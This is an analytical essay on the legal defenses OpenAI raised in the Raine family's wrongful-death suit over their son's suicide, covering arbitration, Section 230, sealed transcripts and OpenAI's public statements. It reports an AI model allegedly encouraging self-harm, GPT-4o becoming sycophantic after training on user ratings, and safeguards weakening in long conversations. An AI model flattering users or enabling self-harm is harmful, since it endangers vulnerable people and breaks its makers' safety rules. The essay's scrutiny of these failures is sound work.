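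Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025) describes a later case, *Williams*, in which a federal court was less favorable to the minor. The minor had disaffirmed "all contracts" rather than "any" contract. The judge treated this as an attack on the terms as a whole that did not specifically reject the clause letting an arbitrator decide whether the dispute belonged in arbitration. This fine distinction concerns who decides that question more than whether minors can cancel contracts. But OpenAI's terms also contain an arbitration clause, so lawyers for young users have reason to draft disaffirmations carefully.

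The Raines therefore have a good way out of the contract if they disaffirm it clearly. Doing so would also prevent OpenAI from using the contract against their wrongful-death claim. That is a risk even though the parents did not agree to the terms Adam accepted, because a California court held in *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988) that a scuba student's signed waiver could defeat his parents' claim over his drowning.

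Disaffirming the terms would defeat OpenAI's argument that Adam had promised to bear the risk himself. OpenAI could still offer its rules as evidence that it warned users and did not intend ChatGPT for self-harm, and it could still argue comparative fault based on what Adam did.

### "The very way it was programmed to act"

According to Carrier Management, Edelson called it amazing that OpenAI would fault Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". His reply draws on the family's allegations about the Model Spec.

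Raine and Raine cite guidelines from July 2022, under which ChatGPT was to refuse requests for self-harm content. They allege that in May 2024, days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced that refusal with instructions to stay in the conversation, give the user room to feel heard and offer crisis resources. In February 2025, about two months before Adam died, OpenAI allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model only to take extra care.

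The published Model Specs support part of this. Under the May 2024 version, the model should help people with mental health problems feel heard and suggest support. Its example of a suicidal user ranks a sympathetic reply that continues the conversation above one that declines to help and refers the person elsewhere. The February 2025 version does put self-harm in a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

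However, both versions also tell the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. If ChatGPT did what the Raines say it did in April 2025, it broke OpenAI's published rules. The comparison with 2022 is also inexact, because the older category was content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, which is not quite the same as a person confiding suicidal thoughts. There is a reasonable safety argument for not turning such a person away.

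Edelson's claim is therefore well supported on the length of the conversations, since OpenAI chose to have ChatGPT keep talking to people in crisis and can hardly blame a user for continuing the conversation. The word "programmed" is less accurate for the alleged encouragement, because OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec but the training does not guarantee that they will. That distinction may not help OpenAI much in court, since a product that departs from its maker's own safety rules can still be defective.

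### Criticism of the pleading, and the case for it

Much of the press treated the terms-of-use argument as both indecent and weak. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* called it "unbelievable" that OpenAI would base any part of its defense on "he broke the TOS". Edelson said in his statement that the company "tries to find fault in everyone else".

OpenAI still had sound legal reasons to plead misuse. In *Williams v. Beechnut Nutrition Corp.* (1986), another case that the Judicial Council of California cites, the manufacturer blamed an injured child's parents for modifying its product or supervising him badly. The court held that defendants must plead such theories as affirmative defenses, so OpenAI risked waiving the misuse defense by leaving it out. California also expects an answer to state the facts behind a defense, not just name it, which helps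 explain why OpenAI listed particular rules that Adam broke.

OpenAI had a better reason to plead misuse than to make the contract arguments, because it needed to preserve comparative fault, which could be worth millions of dollars. It gained much less by accusing a 16-year-old of using ChatGPT without his parents' permission. That breach had little connection to his death, and a court may well let his parents cancel the contract.

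### Section 230

To use Section 230, which is part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, OpenAI has to establish that:

1. it provides an "interactive computer service", a broad term that includes most websites and apps;
2. the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information; and
3. "another information content provider" supplied that information.

ChatGPT probably meets the first condition. The main dispute is over the word "another". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing information, so OpenAI loses the protection if it helped create ChatGPT's replies. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that has written about the Raine case, notes that older platforms transmitted or sorted what people wrote, while generative AI arguably produces the expression itself.

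Before OpenAI filed its answer, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Anderson of the Daily Journal that "Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output." Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said that it was not meant to cover generative AI, although courts give more weight to a statute's text than to its sponsors' later comments.

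OpenAI's best response is that ChatGPT builds its replies from other people's material, namely the text it was trained on and what the user types. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from websites, and a chatbot that summarizes a web page does something similar. But ChatGPT composed the messages at issue in the Raine case for Adam rather than extracting them from text someone else had written.

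OpenAI's own statements make the argument harder to defend. The company writes in *Helping people when they need it most* that it trains ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to professional help and that this logic is "built into model behavior". It also relies on ChatGPT's referrals in its defense, and it would be strange for OpenAI to take credit for those referrals and attribute the harmful replies to somebody else.

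The Raines can also contest the second condition by arguing that they are suing over design. A failure to verify ages or to act on flagged messages is not obviously a publishing decision. Quinn Emanuel finds that courts have sometimes allowed such claims where claims about published content would have failed. OpenAI would answer that the alleged harm came from words on a screen, however the complaint labels its claims.

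Recent rulings mostly favor plaintiffs, although few of them concern chatbots:

- The Character.AI ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), came from a federal court in Florida and concerned the suicide of a 14-year-old. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, reports that the judge was willing to treat the app as a product and found that the defendants owed a duty of care. Because the company's defense was the First Amendment, the ruling is not a precedent on Section 230.
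- In November 2025, a California state judge again rejected a Section 230 defense by social media companies and sent three cases about harm to young users to trial, according to Atkins (2025), in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*.
- In February 2026, another California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's suit over TikTok's allegedly addictive features, as Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reports.
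- In *Bouck*, a suit over online advertising, a court accepted at an early stage that a platform's generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the decision is not binding and that higher courts may not follow it.

*Bouck* is the case closest to OpenAI's situation because it addresses who creates AI-generated material. The social media companies could point to users who had made the videos and posts, but no third party wrote ChatGPT's replies to Adam. OpenAI's Section 230 defense is therefore weaker than the ones these judges rejected.

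If ChatGPT's words count as OpenAI's own, the company can invoke the First Amendment instead. In the Florida State case, a victim's widow is already arguing that free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

A company that loses on Section 230 may also have to wait to appeal. On 10 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of rulings that denied it Section 230 protection (Judge Nguyen, 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). That decision governs only federal courts. In the Raine case, OpenAI could ask a California appeals court to review such a ruling before trial, but the court could decline.

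## The blog post, OpenAI's conduct of the case and its own account of its failures

OpenAI mentioned none of these defenses in the blog post it published on the day it filed its answer. In the post, OpenAI promises to handle court cases about mental health with "care, transparency, and respect", and it lists four principles:

1. Start with the facts and make a genuine effort to understand them.
2. Argue its case respectfully, remembering that these are complex situations in real people's lives.
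3. Be sensitive about the private information that such cases bring into court.
4. Keep improving its technology, whatever happens in the litigation.

Most of the rest of the post justifies the court answer. OpenAI writes that as a defendant it has to respond, that the court needs "the full picture", and that the Raines' original complaint quoted "selective portions" of Adam's chats. It warns that its response contains "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances", and offers the family its sympathy.

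The post does not mention that OpenAI had accused Adam of misusing ChatGPT and breaking its terms of use, or that it denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Nor does it mention anything that ChatGPT got wrong. LexisNexis observed that OpenAI did not publicize the filing and issued a more sympathetic statement on its blog. Bloomberg Law had reported on the filing within hours, so OpenAI was not concealing it, but explaining a court filing to the public without mentioning its most contentious arguments is not very transparent. Edelson, who represents the family, called the filing "disturbing", PC Gamer reports.

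OpenAI's reasons are only partly convincing. It had to respond, because a defendant who ignores a complaint can lose by default. It could have contested causation with a general denial, without describing Adam's mental health, but it did need to state some facts to support its affirmative defenses. The Raines had themselves made some of the painful facts public, including how long Adam had had suicidal thoughts.

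The objection to selective quotation is fair, but it also applies to OpenAI, which chose the parts of the chats that helped its case.

### The sealed transcripts

OpenAI says it limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly and filed the transcripts under seal. That protected the privacy of Adam and the people he wrote about, but it also kept outsiders from checking OpenAI's conclusions.

On 17 December 2025 OpenAI updated the post to say that the Raines had "elected to keep only a select portion" of the transcripts under seal, and that the company would follow the court's decision on what to make public. The two sides could not settle the matter themselves, because in California a judge can seal a record only after finding an interest strong enough to override the public's right of access.

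The family's choice weakens the privacy argument for withholding most of the transcripts from the public, because Adam's parents had the strongest claim to object, but it does not show that OpenAI acted in bad faith in November. Filing under seal gave the family time to decide, and OpenAI could not have made the chats private again once they were public.

The Washington Post's count of suicide warnings appeared ten days after the update, but it relied on the family's lawyers and did not clearly draw on the court file. No ruling on the seal has been publicly reported, and the full transcripts do not appear to be in circulation.

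### The request about Adam's memorial

In October 2025, about a month before the blog post, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's lawyers had asked the Raines for information about Adam's memorial, including a list of attendees. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Makes Bizarre Demand of Family Whose Son Was Allegedly Killed*, describes the request as part of OpenAI's defense strategy. The family's lawyers told the Financial Times that they saw it as deliberate harassment.

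OpenAI's request that Adam's parents provide the guest list from his memorial has a plausible legal purpose. The guests are likely to have known Adam, and OpenAI argues that people around him failed to respond to his distress, so some of them could be witnesses. Wrongful-death damages also depend partly on the relationship the parents lost. But OpenAI could have found most of the same witnesses by asking for the names of Adam's close friends, relatives and teachers instead.

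The request came before the post, so it did not break the post's promises. In the December update, though, OpenAI says it will "continue" to follow its principles, "including by only seeking information that's relevant to the case". Relevance is a low standard for a company that has promised care and respect. In California, it covers almost anything that might lead to admissible evidence, so a relevant request can still be needlessly hurtful.

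### What OpenAI acknowledged outside court

OpenAI has been more forthcoming about its failures elsewhere. The most detailed example is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its post-mortem from 2 May 2025 on an update that made GPT-4o too agreeable. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a post of the same title, compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

OpenAI explains there that it trains its models with reward signals, scores that make some kinds of response more likely and others less likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the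 update anyway. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout, and concluded that the release had been "the wrong call".

Adam died two weeks before that update, so it cannot explain his conversations. But OpenAI admitted to weaknesses in its general process, which probably affected the earlier versions he used. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", yet OpenAI had no specific test for it before releasing an update. Its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide. It wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus". These admissions do not concern the cause of Adam's death, so they do not contradict the court answer, but they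 help the Raines argue that OpenAI was careless.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged rare instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It made a more important admission on 26 August, the day the Raines sued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’*. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of ChatGPT correctly referring a user to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages giving an answer that violates its safeguards.

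OpenAI also disclosed in that post that its software had failed to block some content because it rated the content as less serious than it was. The Raines make a similar allegation about the last photograph Adam sent. OpenAI wrote that it had historically specified one ideal way for its models to behave for all users, and that as ChatGPT grew, it added protections for users it knew to be under 18.

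In court, OpenAI relies on its count of referrals, but the August post's example of a safeguard breakdown starts with a correct referral. The example shows why a count of referrals is poor evidence that the later messages were safe. The post does not strictly contradict the defense, because OpenAI can consistently say that safeguards sometimes weaken and that this did not cause Adam's death. The date OpenAI first learned of the problem could matter a great deal to the negligence claims, but in the post OpenAI says only that it learned this "over time".

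The figures came on 27 October 2025, a month before the answer. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had updated GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default, and reported these results for conversations about suicide and self-harm:

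| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Updated GPT-5 against GPT-4o, with experts reviewing 630 responses to difficult conversations | 52% fewer undesired answers |
| Updated GPT-5 against the August 2025 version, on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations | 91% of answers met OpenAI's standards, up from 77% |
| ChatGPT after the update and new safeguards, in actual use | An estimated 65% fewer answers that fell short of the standards |

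OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations, the setting in which it had admitted weakness two months earlier.

The comparison with GPT-4o is the most relevant to Adam's case. It suggests that OpenAI could build a considerably safer model within months of his death, but does not prove that it could have done so before. The figures need some caution because OpenAI wrote the standards, and the clinicians who rated answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the results do not show how often GPT-4o failed in ordinary use.

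OpenAI had also introduced parental controls in September 2025, which include safety notifications to parents about a teenager's use of ChatGPT. These notifications partly match the parental notice that the Raines want a court to order. In May 2026, OpenAI reported on "safety summaries", which give ChatGPT context about risks that become clear only over time. They improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39% on ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI did not present any of these improvements as an admission about Adam.

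An individual developer at OpenAI described GPT-4o as "insufficiently aligned", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. A model is aligned when it behaves as its makers and users would want.

### Why a defendant may avoid admissions

California law gives companies a reason to express sympathy without admitting fault. Under section 1160 of the state's Evidence Code, plaintiffs cannot use an expression of sympathy to an accident victim's family as an admission of liability, but they can use a statement of fault, even one in the same sentence (Public.Law, *Evidence Code section 1160*). The section may not cover a public blog post, but a lawyer would still advise OpenAI that it could safely say it was sorry for the Raines' loss and would take a risk by saying what it had done wrong. With dozens of suits pending, plaintiffs in other cases could quote the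 same admission. Publishing the results of an internal investigation could also cause OpenAI to lose the right to keep related legal work confidential.

A separate rule, Section 1151 in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*, prevents plaintiffs from using safety measures taken after an accident to prove "negligence or culpable conduct". If a landlord repairs a broken stair after a tenant falls, the tenant cannot use the repair to prove that the landlord was careless. Without this rule, landlords might delay repairs until their lawsuits ended.

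The rule has a large exception in cases against product makers. In the Supreme Court of California's *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), a passenger was badly injured when a vehicle went off a canyon road, and he blamed its aluminum gear box. Three years after the accident, the manufacturer switched to iron. The court let the jury hear about the switch because section 1151 does not apply to strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness. It added that it was unrealistic to expect a mass producer to leave a product unsafe, and risk more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of an improvement out of court.

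The sole dissenter, Justice Clark, argued that manufacturers change their products for many reasons and that jurors may mistake a change for a confession. His argument has some force for ChatGPT because OpenAI updates it constantly. But *Ault* is the law, and the Raines' first two claims are for strict product liability. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, the Raines can probably tell the jury about parental controls and the improvements in GPT-5. The judge could instruct the jury to ignore that evidence when considering negligence.

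Even on negligence, the protection is incomplete. *Subsequent remedial measures* (Schwartz, 2017), a guide by a plaintiffs' lawyer, explains that courts admit evidence of later fixes for other purposes, such as showing that a fix was feasible or contradicting a witness. If an OpenAI engineer testified that nobody could have made GPT-4o safer in long conversations, the Raines could respond with the October 2025 results. Schwartz advises plaintiffs' lawyers to welcome such denials because they let the evidence in. OpenAI could keep it out by conceding that the fix was possible.

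### Whether the lawsuit explains the missing post-mortem

OpenAI has freely announced its fixes, so the rule on later fixes cannot explain why it has published no post-mortem on Adam's case. The risk of admitting fault is a better explanation. OpenAI published the sycophancy post-mortem a week after the bad update, with no publicly known lawsuit over the update. Nothing suggests that OpenAI knew of Adam's death before his parents sued, so it may never have had a chance to investigate without a lawsuit.

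In the sycophancy case, OpenAI could identify one faulty update and restore the previous version. But whatever went wrong in Adam's chats developed over months, and OpenAI would have more trouble tracing it to one decision.

But litigation did not stop OpenAI from admitting on the day of the suit that its safeguards could weaken. It could also have said, in equally general terms, when it first noticed the problem, whether it had tested GPT-4o for it, and what its software was supposed to do after flagging hundreds of a user's messages for self-harm. None of this would require revealing anything from Adam's chats. Saying more would create legal risk, and a cautious lawyer would advise against it, but OpenAI has already accepted some of that risk. The lawsuit is therefore a good explanation for why OpenAI has not admitted fault in Adam's death, but a weaker one for why it has not explained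 how its testing and monitoring worked.

### The same approach in 2026

OpenAI restated its approach in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published on 27 February after the court had coordinated the California cases. The update repeated the four principles almost word for word and asked readers to "reserve judgment". It said that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances, a milder version of OpenAI's complaint about selective quotation. It also announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support. It did not discuss what had gone wrong in any of the cases.

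In the Florida State University shooting suit, OpenAI also argues that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360. This defense is more conventional than the one against the Raines. Courts are generally reluctant to hold a company responsible for a crime that one stranger commits against another, whereas Adam was OpenAI's customer.

The closer parallel is the litigation over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025, but she opened another. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's motion to dismiss the suits, in which the company accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her chats selectively. OpenAI also denies having the special duty to warn that psychotherapists have when a patient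 threatens a particular person. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. These counts have the same weakness as the count of referrals in Adam's case.

OpenAI also asked the court to seal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs, citing Canadian privacy law, a police investigation and a US law on electronic communications. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected this "blanket" request on 3 December 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She noted that neither the police nor the provincial government had asked for sealing, and allowed only narrow redactions, chiefly of dangerous technical advice. OpenAI is separately challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy regulator to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian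 Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

Yet Altman had written to the people of Tumbler Ridge in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police to the banned account. The letter does not contradict the motion, since a company can regret failing to do something the law did not require. But it shows that OpenAI can name a specific failure even when lawsuits are an obvious possibility, and no comparable statement about Adam has appeared.

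State governments have since challenged OpenAI's public statements in court. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states filed separate suits against the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety while its products were harmful. The states are seeking court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Florida had sued in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar suit that also names Altman.

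OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had "industry-leading" protections for different age groups and that "no system can be perfect", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also pointed to its parental controls and promised further safeguards.

An admission mostly helps the plaintiff in a wrongful-death case, but when a state accuses a company of hiding risks, as in these suits, the company benefits from having disclosed them. OpenAI can cite its August 2025 post as evidence that it warned the public about long conversations, but the states can ask why it did not do so earlier, since Adam had died four months before the post.
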